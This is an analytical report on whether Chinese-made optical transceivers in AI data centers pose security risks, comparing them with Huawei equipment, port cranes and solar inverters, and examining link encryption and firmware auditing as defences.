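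The most specific American accusation against Huawei concerns lawful interception, a feature that lets police with a warrant copy a suspect's calls. Most countries require phone networks to have it, and only a few employees of the phone company should be able to use it. In February 2020, US officials told The Wall Street Journal that Huawei had secretly kept its own access to the interception interfaces for more than a decade. They had shared this intelligence with allies, including Britain and Germany, but they published no technical evidence and did not say that Huawei had used the access. Huawei denied the accusation, saying that only the phone company's certified staff could reach the interface and that Huawei employees could not enter a customer's network without permission.

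Lawful interception is a weak point regardless of who makes the equipment. In 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers used the interception functions of Ericsson switches to listen to about 100 phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. In 2024, US agencies found that Chinese hackers had broken into several American phone companies, which did not depend on Huawei, and copied information connected with court-ordered wiretaps.

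Transceivers have no feature for copying selected traffic for someone else, and no law requires one. Some of their test functions can send a signal back to its source, but an engineer who found a function that copied selected traffic would know that it didn't belong there.

The most serious published claim of actual misuse is a December 2021 Bloomberg report, citing former security officials, that a Huawei software update had infected an Australian phone company's equipment in 2012. The added code supposedly recorded traffic, sent it to China and deleted itself after a few days. Huawei denied this too, and nobody has published the code. If the story is true, it is the closest precedent for a malicious update to a transceiver module, although ordinary modules lack the circuits needed to read packets, and an update could not add them.

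Britain has published the most detailed examination of Huawei's equipment of any country. Under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened an evaluation center in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. Huawei owned the center, but the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed the technical work, and the center's analysts needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* covers 2019, when just under 40 staff evaluated 42 products and four larger network setups.

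The analysts found many basic errors, such as default passwords, weak cryptography and code that let outsiders overwrite a device's memory. The worst flaws were in broadband equipment, in code reachable from customers' connections. Phone companies had to take what the board called "extraordinary action". Huawei's repair introduced another major flaw, and the NCSC then required Huawei to rewrite the code.

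The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. It knew of no attack in Britain that had used them. Its judgment about the cause deserves some weight because the analysts had studied Huawei's code for years, but code rarely shows whether a flaw is deliberate. The NCSC also warned that many kinds of attackers could exploit the defects. The board gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risk in the long term.

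The analysts also had trouble proving that the source code they inspected produced exactly the program that phone companies were running, a match called binary equivalence. By the end of 2019 they had checked this for eight product builds, but each one still took a special project. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four phone companies, so the analysts could not inspect one version and assume the others were the same.

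Anyone who inspected module firmware would face the same two problems. The work would be easier because a module's firmware is much smaller than a base station's software. But module makers have no public equivalent of the Banbury center, so outsiders don't know whether the makers' code is better or worse than Huawei's.

A year later, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* credited Huawei with "sustained progress" on individual flaws but found no overall improvement in quality. Huawei quoted that praise in its reply, according to Capacity's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*. The board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC examined. A buyer who wants a supplier to pay for inspections should settle in the contract who chooses the products.

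By then the British government had decided to remove Huawei from 5G. In January 2020 it allowed the company's equipment with a cap of 35%, according to TechRadar's *UK security experts criticise Huawei practices again*. In July it banned new purchases from the end of the year and told phone companies to remove existing 5G equipment by 2027. It changed course because new American sanctions cut Huawei off from American chip technology, and the NCSC concluded that it could not vouch for whatever Huawei used instead. The analysts in Banbury had already begun to see products with substitute parts and expected to need much more time to study the hardware.

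Something similar could happen with transceivers. The American DSP in a Chinese module is one of the better reasons to trust it. If export controls or Chinese industrial policy led module makers to switch to Chinese DSPs, Chinese companies would control both the firmware and the DSP. A restriction meant to make modules safer could then make the remaining Chinese ones harder to trust.

The United States put Huawei on the FCC's Covered List in March 2021. In 2020 and 2024, Congress provided nearly $5 billion in total to help small phone companies, many of them rural, replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker.

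### Chinese port cranes

A ship-to-shore crane lifts containers between a ship and the quay. Its computers control the motors and record faults and usage. *STS 2025 order book & trends* (van der Poel, 2026) covers 197 publicly reported crane deliveries in 2025. The Shanghai company ZPMC made almost 70% of these cranes, and Chinese companies together made more than 80%. Chinese companies also made nearly 80% of the ship-to-shore cranes at US ports, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Issuance of Maritime Security (MARSEC) Directive 105-5* (2024).

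The Coast Guard's main worry is that these port cranes are designed to be controlled, serviced and programmed remotely. Remote access saves a port from waiting for a technician to fly in from Shanghai, but it might also let an intruder or the maker stop a crane while it is unloading a ship. A crane carrying many tons can injure people if it moves unexpectedly, so the possible physical harm is more direct than with any other equipment in this comparison.

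In early 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that congressional investigators had found cellular modems on some ZPMC cranes. These modems connect to the mobile phone network, so their traffic can bypass a port's firewall. In September 2024, the Republican majorities of two House committees wrote in a joint report that some of the modems were not part of the ports' contracts with ZPMC, that some were connected to the computers that operate the cranes, and that ZPMC had repeatedly asked ports for remote access. The modems appeared to be for diagnostics and maintenance.

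The committees also criticized how the cranes are assembled. Western companies such as Swiss-based ABB supply control systems for many of the cranes, but ZPMC's workers install them in China. This gives a company that the committees don't trust access to a trusted supplier's control systems, much as a Chinese module factory has access to the American DSPs it installs.

ZPMC denied that its cranes were a cybersecurity risk. The Chinese foreign ministry called the claims of data collection "completely nonsense", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *ZPMC-made cranes pose no cybersecurity threat, says company* (2024). *The Maritime Executive*'s *Ports Provide Context Refuting Overblown Reports of “Chinese Spy Cranes”* (2024) quotes the American Association of Port Authorities' reply that port equipment had caused no known security breaches. The association repeated this after the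 House report came out, as AJOT's *AAPA responds to port security joint House Homeland China Select report* shows.

Ports have a financial reason to play down the danger, since the association says Chinese subsidies let ZPMC sell cranes for half what competitors charge. Coast Guard Rear Admiral John Vann's testimony to Congress in February 2024 is better evidence. He said that the Coast Guard, which was assessing 200 cranes for weaknesses, had not found malware, but that the cranes' remote features were vulnerable.

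The two statements are compatible. An inspector can find a modem and no malware, and an attacker can send malware through the modem the next day, so a clean inspection is only mildly reassuring. It would be more reassuring for an ordinary module, whose firmware stays the same until the customer loads a new version. An inspector who fully understood that firmware would also know what it could do next year.

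The Coast Guard left the cranes in service and ordered their owners to manage the risk. It issued directives in February and November 2024, but both contain sensitive security information, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are. In January 2025 it published general cybersecurity rules for ports and ships. Lennon (2026) reports in *Coast Guard Establishes Office of Maritime Cybersecurity Policy* that the Coast Guard has since created a central office for such rules.

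Replacing the cranes would be slow. Some commenters on a proposed tariff told the US trade office that buyers often wait more than two years for a new crane, according to India Seatrade News, and a crane normally lasts 15 to 20 years. In October 2025, the U.S. Trade Representative (2025) announced an extra 100% duty on Chinese cranes. Within weeks, the US government suspended the duty through November 9, 2026, as part of a trade truce with China, according to gCaptain.

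Even a suspended duty led some ports to consider upgrading old cranes to avoid buying new ones, according to a report summarized in the National Association of Manufacturers' *Crane Tariffs Likely to Set Back Port Upgrades*. Most of the old cranes are Chinese, so a measure meant to reduce dependence on China could keep Chinese cranes on American docks for longer. A restriction on new transceivers could have the same effect if data centers kept using their existing Chinese modules longer than planned.

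### Solar inverters

A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Its built-in computer controls how much power it delivers and when it disconnects. Most inverters connect to their maker's servers, so that owners can check their output on a phone and the maker can diagnose faults and update the firmware. The maker of a popular home inverter, or an intruder who gets into its servers, can therefore send commands to a very large number of inverters at once.

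One inverter has little effect on the grid, but many acting together could cause a blackout. Operators of the main European grid plan for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. That is the combined capacity of 300,000 home inverters of 10 kilowatts each. In a 2025 study for the trade group SolarPower Europe, the consulting firm DNV found that more than a dozen manufacturers, Chinese and Western, each controlled much more than 3 gigawatts of capacity. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, supply more than half of the world's inverters, according to the research firm Wood Mackenzie.

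In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts who had taken apart Chinese inverters had found communication devices, including cellular radios, that the product documents didn't mention. They had also found similar devices in some Chinese batteries. An undocumented radio could bypass even a careful operator's defenses, because someone who has blocked an inverter's known internet connection would have no reason to look for a second one.

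The report gave other engineers very little to check. Reuters relied on two unnamed people who did not identify the manufacturers, and it could not establish how many inverters the experts had examined. The devices could also have an innocent explanation. Many inverters are advertised as having a radio, and a manufacturer that uses one circuit board in several models might not mention the radio in some manuals. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that undisclosed functions might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know about them. The devices may well exist, but the report doesn't show that anyone installed them for sabotage.

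There is much better evidence that a maker's software can disable inverters customers already have. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and several other countries, and their screens displayed a message that they were not allowed in the country. An American company, Sol-Ark, had the rights to sell Deye-made inverters in the United States, and the affected ones had apparently reached customers through unofficial sellers. Deye attributed the shutdown to an automatic authorization check. Reuters later reported that the shutdown had led to a dispute between the two companies, but could not determine how many inverters had stopped working or whether this had harmed any grid.

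The motive seems to have been commercial, and no public evidence connects the Chinese government to the shutdown. But a hostile shutdown could use the same mechanism. Deye was able to turn off inverters that people had paid for, and it was willing to do so despite an exporter's strong incentive to keep its customers happy.

In optics, the switch maker is best placed to do something similar. Some switch makers program their switches to reject modules whose stored identity is not on an approved list, so a software update to the switch could shut out modules that previously worked. The module maker has no such control over the switch.

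On July 28, 2026, the FCC (2026) added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List, which blocks the sale of new models. It acted on a finding by a group of US security agencies that foreign firms could "turn off the inverters or use them to collect and exfiltrate data". The listing applied to inverters made in any foreign country, even by American companies. According to Arnold & Porter's *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), an American company that assembles inverters overseas can, like a foreign competitor, either apply for an exemption or move enough production to the United States.

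Less than a month later, on August 20, the FCC (2026) narrowed the listing to inverters that can feed power into the grid and that contain, or can accept, a component for remote communication. The Pentagon had advised that inverters without a grid connection could cause only local damage, which their owners could generally manage. The FCC also closed a possible gap by explicitly including wired connections such as Ethernet, since the first version had named only wireless connections and "similar" ones.

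The changes to the technical test make sense, because someone could endanger the grid only by controlling many connected inverters at once. The exemptions are harder to justify on security grounds. An inverter that qualifies for a US manufacturing tax credit no longer counts as foreign-made. The credit excludes products made with significant help from certain foreign entities, which is somewhat relevant to security, but nobody has to examine the inverter's software. *It Happened*, an analysis by the American law firm Stoel Rives, notes that companies seeking an individual exemption must commit to manufacturing in the United States, and that the decision doesn't depend on the product's security.

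The FCC also let makers keep sending protective software and firmware updates to inverters it had already authorized. These updates fix known flaws that criminals could otherwise exploit, but they also mean that companies the government distrusts can still change the code on inverters in American homes.

Lithuania took a more targeted approach in November 2024, when its parliament voted to block Chinese companies' remote access to solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. Owners can keep a Chinese inverter if its maker can't control it. Ordinary transceivers would already meet that standard.

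### The four side by side

The table describes typical equipment, but there are exceptions. A phone company or port can block the maker's access to the equipment, and a few specialized transceivers have a network connection that ordinary ones lack.

| | Huawei network equipment | Chinese port cranes | Solar inverters | Optical transceivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside connection | Yes, through the phone company's management network | Often, sometimes through a cellular modem | Usually, through the internet or a cellular radio | None of their own |
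| Vendor's remote access | Common for support, with the customer's permission | Possible by design | Routine, for monitoring and updates | None; the customer loads any update |
| Ability to read data | High: calls, messages and locations | Low: crane usage and perhaps cargo movements | Low: power output and household use | Low without added circuits; small secrets with them |
| Physical harm possible | Indirect, such as failed emergency calls | Direct: moving loads, blocked ports | Power cuts if many fail together | Little; mainly lost computing |
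| Ease of replacement | Hard: years for a national network | Hard: often over two years for one crane | Easy for one, slow for millions of sites | Minutes for one, but too few alternative suppliers |
| Supplier concentration | A few companies worldwide; Huawei is the largest | Very high: ZPMC made almost 70% of recent deliveries | High: two Chinese companies supply over half | High: Innolight has 34% of revenue, all Chinese suppliers about 60% |
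| Public evidence of misuse | Disputed reports, no published proof | None | Deye's shutdown, apparently commercial | None |

The connection matters so much because it lets a supplier, or a government behind it, wait until after delivery to decide whether to cause harm. Someone could write a harmful command for an inverter on the first day of a war, whereas an ordinary module would need the harmful function put in before delivery or installed by the customer. Harrell (2025), in *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data*, considers regular updates from China a particularly serious risk. To show the damage an update can do, Harrell cites an accident in July 2024, when a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, at a cost of perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion.

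A module might have a connection that buyers don't know about, like those that caused alarm in cranes and inverters. But a hidden radio would work much better in a crane, which stands outdoors, than in a module, whose metal cage and rack would block much of the signal.

A supplier would also have no good excuse if an inspector found a hidden radio or packet filter in a standard 800-gigabit module, because no ordinary customer wants a transceiver to send messages by itself. By contrast, ZPMC could plausibly call a modem on a crane a maintenance tool, and an inverter maker can say that its customers want to see their output on a phone. The lack of an excuse should discourage spying more than sabotage, which can pass for an ordinary fault.

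Transceivers are harder to inspect than cranes because there are so many of them. The Coast Guard could set out to assess 200 cranes, and port staff know each crane individually. A large AI data center has hundreds of thousands of modules, and technicians swap them routinely. Modules of the same model should be alike, so a laboratory could learn a lot about them by examining a few. But a supplier targeting one customer could alter only that customer's shipment, and the laboratory would need to examine modules from that shipment to detect the change.

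Few outsiders have looked for security flaws in transceivers. A government-supervised laboratory examined Huawei's equipment, the Coast Guard examined the cranes, and independent researchers have studied the inverters. In 2025, the security company Forescout published 46 new flaws in products from Sungrow, its Chinese competitor Growatt and the German company SMA. The lack of public cases involving transceivers would be more reassuring if researchers had examined them as closely.

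The Pentagon dropped inverters that can't connect to the grid because their failure stays local. By the same reasoning, physical harm from transceiver failures should worry the government less than harm from failures of grid-connected inverters, because transceiver failures stay inside one operator's data centers. An operator might lose weeks of training, but the failure wouldn't cut off its neighbors' electricity.

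The one way the damage might spread is through the power grid. GPUs draw much less power when they stop working, so a sudden network failure at a very large site could remove hundreds of megawatts of demand in moments. In July 2024, data centers in northern Virginia dropped about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once when a fault on a power line made them switch to backup supplies, but grid operators kept the system stable. A network failure would have to stop several large sites together to remove that much demand, and even then a blackout would be unlikely.

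None of the four cases includes published proof that the Chinese government used a supplier's equipment to attack a customer. Harrell examined a broader list of major cyber incidents since 2006, kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and found none that clearly relied on a large international Chinese technology company. Some incidents may have involved one in ways that investigators haven't disclosed.

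Harrell suggests that Beijing may be holding back until Chinese products are too embedded for customers to remove easily. This would explain the record, but so would the simpler idea that Chinese hackers don't need the suppliers' help. They got into American phone companies without it. Harrell's explanation is also hard to test, because we would expect the same lack of incidents if the equipment were safe.

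### Is the Huawei comparison spurious?

Cignal AI calls the comparison with Huawei "spurious" because a transceiver, unlike Huawei's equipment, has no outside management connection. Cignal AI is mostly right about access. Huawei's equipment had network addresses, accepted remote commands, processed packets and contained a built-in wiretapping feature. An ordinary transceiver has none of these capabilities. Someone who wanted to spy on a network would much rather control its core system than its transceivers.

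But Cignal AI was responding to a worry about dependence. It quotes Reuters as writing that China hawks in the administration wanted to avoid another situation like Huawei, whose equipment was "deeply embedded" in the United States. That worry would make sense even if nobody could send commands to a module. The officials fear that they will discover a problem, or be in a conflict, after the equipment has become too expensive to remove.

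Judging by Cignal AI's own figures, this fear seems better founded for transceivers than it was for Huawei. Cignal AI estimates that Huawei only ever had about $150 million of equipment in the United States, while its other estimates imply that Innolight sells the big US cloud companies ten times that much in a single quarter. Cignal AI uses the contrast to show how disruptive a ban would be, but it also shows how dependent American buyers already are.

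The $150 million figure probably understates Huawei's whole American presence, since replacing the Huawei and ZTE equipment in small networks is expected to cost nearly $5 billion. The figure may cover only optical equipment, the market that Cignal AI follows, while the replacement cost includes labor, new equipment and ZTE's share. But even if Huawei's true total was several times higher, Innolight would pass it within a year.

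Chinese transceivers are technically easier to replace than Huawei equipment. Huawei's customers often found that its radios worked properly only with other Huawei equipment, so replacing one part could mean replacing a whole site. Transceivers follow common standards, so a data center can put a Coherent module in a slot that held an Innolight one, after testing it. Operators can also change suppliers each time they move to faster links. They still depend on Chinese companies because there are too few factories elsewhere. Cignal AI expects that Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer that builds modules for NVIDIA and others, would need years to replace the largest Chinese suppliers.

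The comparison with Huawei also holds for code quality. After years of work, Britain's analysts reported dangerous mistakes that many kinds of attackers could have used, but did not attribute them to the Chinese state. Cignal AI's argument about connections doesn't address such mistakes, and a flaw in a module's firmware can cause an outage even in an American switch.

The difference in access may also shrink if ordinary modules get the Ethernet management connection that the industry is considering. If operators then gave each module a network address and let its maker collect diagnostic data over the internet, as inverter makers do, transceivers would have the same weakness that worried officials in the other three.

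## Would encrypting the links remove the risk?

Encryption would remove most of the risk of spying if the hosts encrypt the data and the module never receives the key. The module could not then read the data, or change it without the receiving host detecting the change. It could still stop working or attack the host over the management interface. Large cloud companies encrypt the links between their buildings and much of the traffic inside those buildings. They have published much less about the networks that connect GPUs during training, where most of the modules are.

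### How MACsec protects a link

MACsec is the usual standard for encrypting traffic between two directly connected Ethernet devices, such as two switches. IEEE first published it as *802.1AE* in 2006. The sending switch encrypts each frame (the unit Ethernet uses to carry a packet across one link), and the receiving switch decrypts it.

The two switches first need a shared key. Both already have the same long-term secret, often entered by an administrator. A companion protocol called MACsec Key Agreement lets each switch verify that the other has this secret, and selects one of them as the key server. The key server creates a random session key, encrypts it with a key derived from the long-term secret, and sends it to the other switch. These messages pass through the modules, but a module without the long-term secret can't decrypt the session key.

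The sending switch then adds a tag to every frame, just after the hardware addresses of the sender and receiver. According to Nokia's *MACsec 802.1AE header*, the tag includes a number that identifies the key, a packet number, and sometimes an identifier for the sender. It takes up 8 bytes, or 16 with the sender's identifier.

Next, the switch encrypts everything after the tag, including the packet's IP addresses, with the AES cipher. The result depends on the packet number as well as the key, so identical frames look different once encrypted. The switch must never use a packet number twice with the same key, because an eavesdropper could then compare the two frames and work out parts of their contents. Packet numbers originally had 32 bits. An 800-gigabit link sending 4,096-byte frames would use up all 4.3 billion numbers in about three minutes and then need a new key. In 2013 IEEE added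 longer numbers, which would last thousands of years at that speed.

The switch also calculates a 16-byte check value from the key and the frame, and adds it to the end of the frame. The receiving switch repeats the calculation and discards the frame if the results differ. It also rejects frames with old packet numbers, so a module can't record a valid frame and resend it later.

Ordinary transmission errors usually make a frame fail Ethernet's own, simpler checksum first. If a frame passes that checksum but fails the MACsec check, the failure is a useful warning that someone may have deliberately altered it on the link.

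MACsec can also check frames for tampering without encrypting them. In that mode, a module can read all of the traffic but can't change it unnoticed, so using MACsec doesn't guarantee secrecy.

### What a module can still learn

A module on an encrypted link can still see the hardware addresses, the tag, and the size and timing of every frame. If every switch in the network routes packets, the hardware addresses identify only the two ends of the link, so they are of little use to a spy.

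The timing of traffic is more revealing. GPUs exchange results at every training step, so a module could detect when a job starts and stops and measure how long each step takes. On a front-end link, it might be able to estimate the length of a model's answer. IEEE's standard now includes privacy protection, which can hide the original addresses and pad frames so that their sizes reveal less. But padding uses bandwidth, which a busy training network can rarely spare.

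Encryption also prevents several other attacks. The receiving switch discards any packet the module makes up, because the module can't calculate a valid check value. The module loses the simplest way to send stolen data out of the building or to attack other machines. An outsider would also find it harder to trigger sabotage with a pattern hidden in ordinary traffic, because encryption changes the pattern before the module receives it. A timer would still work as a trigger, and a cruder signal might also work.

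This protection depends on the switch refusing to send unencrypted data. Some equipment can fall back to unencrypted traffic if the key agreement fails, so that the network keeps running. A module that could recognize and block the key messages might cause this fallback on purpose. It is safer to keep the link closed until encryption works. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does this on a service that connects its network to its partners' networks, according to its *Implementing encryption in transit across connectivity patterns with VPC Encryption Controls*.

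### Where the keys are

If the host encrypts the data, the data is already unreadable when it reaches the module. Extreme Networks' *MACsec* describes such equipment, in which the management card runs the key agreement and a separate chip, the PHY, encrypts each packet. Microsoft also encrypts packets on its network devices before sending them between data centers, according to *Does Azure GRS replicate data securely?* (Wibowo, 2023), a Microsoft employee's answer to a customer.

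A module with the right chip could encrypt the data itself, which might be attractive on long links because the operator wouldn't need to replace its switches. The encryption would protect the data from someone tapping the fiber, but not from the module's maker, because the host would send the module unencrypted data and the module would hold the key. An American DSP might not solve the problem, because the host would probably have to pass the key through the module maker's firmware.

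AWS says it uses "optical encryption" as well as MACsec on links between its sites, but does not explain which device holds the optical keys. A buyer worried about modules should ask before counting such a link as protected.

Encryption in a switch also leaves the link from the server to the switch unprotected if the server doesn't encrypt. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) describes a system in which a programmable switch encrypts traffic between servers, so that the servers don't need expensive network cards. In this system, the data passes through two modules in readable form before the switch encrypts it.

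The keys are also only as safe as the host that stores them. A module that took over its host through a software flaw could steal them. MACsec protects the traffic on the fiber but doesn't cover the replies a module sends over the management interface.

### Encrypting from server to server

With MACsec, every switch decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again for the next link. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* points out that the operator must therefore trust every switch on the path. The article promotes Rambus, which sells encryption designs for chips, but this limitation is real.

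The alternative is to encrypt the data once, in the sending server's network card, and decrypt it in the receiving server's card. On the longest path in a three-layer cluster, neither the twelve modules nor the switches could then read the data. Unlike MACsec, this method leaves the IP addresses visible because switches need them to forward packets, so a module could detect which servers were communicating.

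Server-to-server encryption can also interfere with computation done by the switches. Aubrey's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* describes a feature called SHARP that lets switches inside a rack add up results from many GPUs, which can halve the traffic for one common operation. A switch can't normally add numbers that it can't decrypt. An operator that used a similar feature between racks would have to give up either the feature or the encryption, or else give the switches the keys.

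IPsec is the oldest of the main server-to-server methods, and companies often use it to connect offices or data centers. Google Cloud says that when it was looking for a solution, the available hardware could handle only a small number of IPsec connections, and IPsec couldn't give each connection between programs its own key. Google therefore designed PSP to provide separate keys. A network card can recalculate a PSP key from a master key and a number in the packet, so it doesn't have to store millions of keys.

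Google uses PSP within and between its data centers and has published the design for others to use. But *PSP Security Protocol*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes support only for TCP, the protocol behind most ordinary internet connections. GPU training usually relies on another technology, remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card copies data directly into another machine's memory.

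*The Life of a Token* (2026) describes the two usual ways of running RDMA between AI servers: InfiniBand, a separate kind of network, and RoCE, which carries RDMA over Ethernet. RDMA has no encryption of its own. An operator can encrypt RoCE traffic with MACsec, or with IPsec or PSP if the network cards support it, but none of these encrypts native InfiniBand traffic.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, has designed a replacement for RoCE with a built-in security layer. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC*, the consortium published the first version in June 2025, and the new protocol and RoCE are expected to coexist for some time. The security layer borrows ideas from IPsec and PSP. It can also give a whole group of machines one key, according to heise online's *This is what the new standard for Ethernet in AI clusters*.

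A job with 100,000 network cards has about 5 billion possible pairs, so a separate key for every pair would be hard to manage. Group keys greatly reduce the number of keys, but an intruder who takes over one server can then read the whole group's traffic. A malicious module gains nothing from this, because it has no key.

| Method | Who encrypts and decrypts | Addresses a module can see | Use with GPU traffic |
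|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | The two ends of each link | Hardware addresses | Any Ethernet link, if both ends support it |
| IPsec | Two servers or sites | IP addresses | RoCE, with suitable network cards |
| PSP | Two servers, with a key for each connection | IP addresses | RoCE, with suitable network cards |
| Ultra Ethernet security | Network cards in the same job | IP addresses | Designed for it, but new |
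| Encrypted NVLink | GPUs in one server or rack | None, because the links are copper | Only inside the server or rack |

### What encryption costs

MACsec adds up to 32 bytes to each frame, 16 for the tag and 16 for the check value. That is about 2% of a 1,500-byte frame, a common size on ordinary networks, and 0.8% of a 4,096-byte frame, but half of a 64-byte frame. PSP typically adds 40 bytes, or about 1% of a 4,096-byte packet. Training mostly moves large blocks of data, so either method uses little of the bandwidth.

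Speed used to be a more serious obstacle. NVIDIA writes that traditional encryption methods often struggle above 100 gigabits per second, but that its newer network cards can encrypt IPsec and PSP traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second. Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)* describes a circuit design that can apply Ultra Ethernet's security at up to 1.6 terabits per second. These are vendors' figures for their own products, and chip makers must build the Rambus design into a chip before data centers can use it.

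Delay is harder to avoid than the extra bytes. In *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC*, a talk on an NVIDIA network card, Burstein (2025) gives a network round trip of 5 to 10 microseconds. If encrypting and decrypting a frame took 100 nanoseconds in total, MACsec on six links would add 1.2 microseconds to the round trip, an increase of 12% to 24%. Encryption between the servers would add only 0.2 microseconds. Either delay would hardly affect large transfers but would slow jobs that exchange many small messages.

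The most detailed measurements come from encrypted NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs in the same server or rack. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested four B200 GPUs with encryption on and off. Encryption reduced copying speed by about 11% when dedicated circuits did the copying and by about 18% when the GPUs' main processors did. Small writes from one GPU to another took about four times as long. This delay is a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the model, often on different GPUs.

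The test also covered all-reduce, the operation in which GPUs combine their results during training. The paper says encryption slowed it by about 10%, but the speeds it reports, 185 gigabytes per second without encryption and 156 with it, amount to a 16% drop.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a much smaller slowdown, with up to 98% of normal performance under its full set of protections. Both figures can be right, because GPUs spend only part of their time communicating. Slowing all-reduce from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second would make a training step about 2% longer if all-reduce took a tenth of the step, and about 9% longer if it took half.

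NVLink runs over copper in current racks, so its encryption doesn't protect any data from optical modules. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes NVIDIA's newest rack as having "every bus encrypted in transit", which could mislead a buyer because it covers only the processors and NVLink inside the rack. The network cards need to separately protect data that leaves the rack through optical modules.

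### How much do AI data centers encrypt?

Cignal AI writes that the big cloud companies specify MACsec "in many cases", but gives no source. The companies' own documents support this for links between buildings. AWS automatically uses optical encryption and MACsec on traffic between its regions and between groups of data centers within a region. Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements* describes MACsec on traffic between data centers.

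When AWS connects customers' private networks within a region, it encrypts at the physical level only on links outside its physical control, not on those inside its buildings. This protects against a stranger tapping a fiber in the street, but a malicious module would already be inside the building because the company had bought and installed it.

MACsec therefore has its clearest documented use on the long links between data centers, where Chinese modules are least common.

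Google also offers MACsec for links between customers' routers and its own. Google Cloud's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview* warns customers that the service provides no encryption inside Google, so the offering doesn't show that Google uses MACsec throughout its network.

AWS and Google encrypt traffic inside their data centers, mostly without MACsec. AWS (2025) describes how its own network hardware, Nitro, automatically encrypts traffic between modern servers with a 256-bit key, and claims this doesn't slow the network. Since Nitro encrypts the data before it reaches a module, it should protect against a spying module as well as MACsec would.

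AWS's main AI servers support this. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists models with NVIDIA's B200 and GB200 chips and others with Amazon's Trainium chips. The two machines must be in the same region and on the same private network or two that are directly connected, and the traffic between them must not pass through a device such as a load balancer.

AWS doesn't specify there whether the protection covers its Elastic Fabric Adapter, the network interface that large training jobs use. It probably does, because the wording is broad enough to include the adapter, which runs on the same Nitro hardware. A customer with valuable model weights should still ask AWS for a written answer.

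Google is more explicit about what it leaves out. In *Encryption in transit*, last updated in April 2025, Google Cloud promises to encrypt customer data within its networks, using PSP wherever suitable network cards are available. But it treats two kinds of connection inside its AI supercomputers as separate from those networks: NVLink, which connects GPUs, and ICI, which connects Google's own AI chips, TPUs.

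Google uses optical ICI links to connect TPUs in different racks, so training data may pass through modules that its encryption promise doesn't cover. ICI traffic may still be encrypted, since Google says only that the promise doesn't apply to it. The promise might cover GPU traffic between servers, since the only GPU link it excludes is NVLink, but Google doesn't mention RDMA.

Microsoft uses MACsec between sites and also offers encryption between virtual machines, the rented computers that share its servers. That doesn't show whether it encrypts traffic within its largest training clusters. Companies that train models on private clusters have less reason to publish such details, because they have no cloud customers to reassure.

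Equipment for encrypting these networks is increasingly available. NVIDIA lists hardware support for IPsec, TLS (the protocol that protects websites) and PSP on its ConnectX-9 card, but not for MACsec. An operator that relied on MACsec alone might be unable to protect the links between servers and their first switches, which make up a third of the links in Corning's reference design. Server-to-server encryption would protect those links too, but the data sheet doesn't show whether operators have turned it on.

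Cignal AI's claim about MACsec is well supported for links between buildings but unproven inside AI clusters. Its conclusion about data theft is somewhat better supported, because Nitro and PSP can keep data from a module as well as MACsec can. The greatest uncertainty is about training traffic on RDMA networks, and only the operators can resolve it.

### A module that stops working

No form of encryption can stop a module from turning off its laser or damaging every frame it sends. The receiving switch will detect and discard the damaged frames, which keeps false data out of the training run but doesn't replace the missing data.

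Encryption also adds a way for a link to fail. If two switches can't agree on a new key, perhaps because an administrator changed the secret on only one of them, a link that requires encryption will stop carrying traffic even though both modules work normally.

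## Can operators audit modules and contain a bad one?

Operators can audit a module's firmware if the supplier cooperates, but they can rarely rule out a hidden circuit in a chip. Containing a bad module is easier than finding one. Many containment measures are cheap, and they work whether the cause is an implant, a flaw or an ordinary defect. They matter most against sabotage, which link encryption can't prevent.

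### Reviewing the firmware

A firmware audit starts with the source code, the human-readable form of the program. The program in a module's microcontroller is small, so a few experts could probably read all of it in weeks. They would look for undocumented commands and for code that waits for a certain number of running hours. A module may have a legitimate reason to count its hours, since OIF lists the laser's age as an optional reading, so the reviewers would need to check what else uses the count.

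The DSP's code usually belongs to Marvell or Broadcom, so reviewers need a second company's permission to read it. They may also miss a planted bug, because it looks like any other bug.

The reviewers must then show that the code they read is the code in the product. They compile the source with the maker's tools and check whether the result matches the shipped file, usually by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. Britain's analysts struggled with this step for Huawei's equipment. A buyer can make it easier by requiring in the contract that the maker's build process always produce the same file from the same source.

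Even a matching firmware file doesn't prove that a particular module runs it. Operators can't confirm this by reading the firmware back through the management interface, because hostile firmware could return a clean copy. A laboratory can avoid this problem by reading the memory chip directly, unless the maker has locked it.

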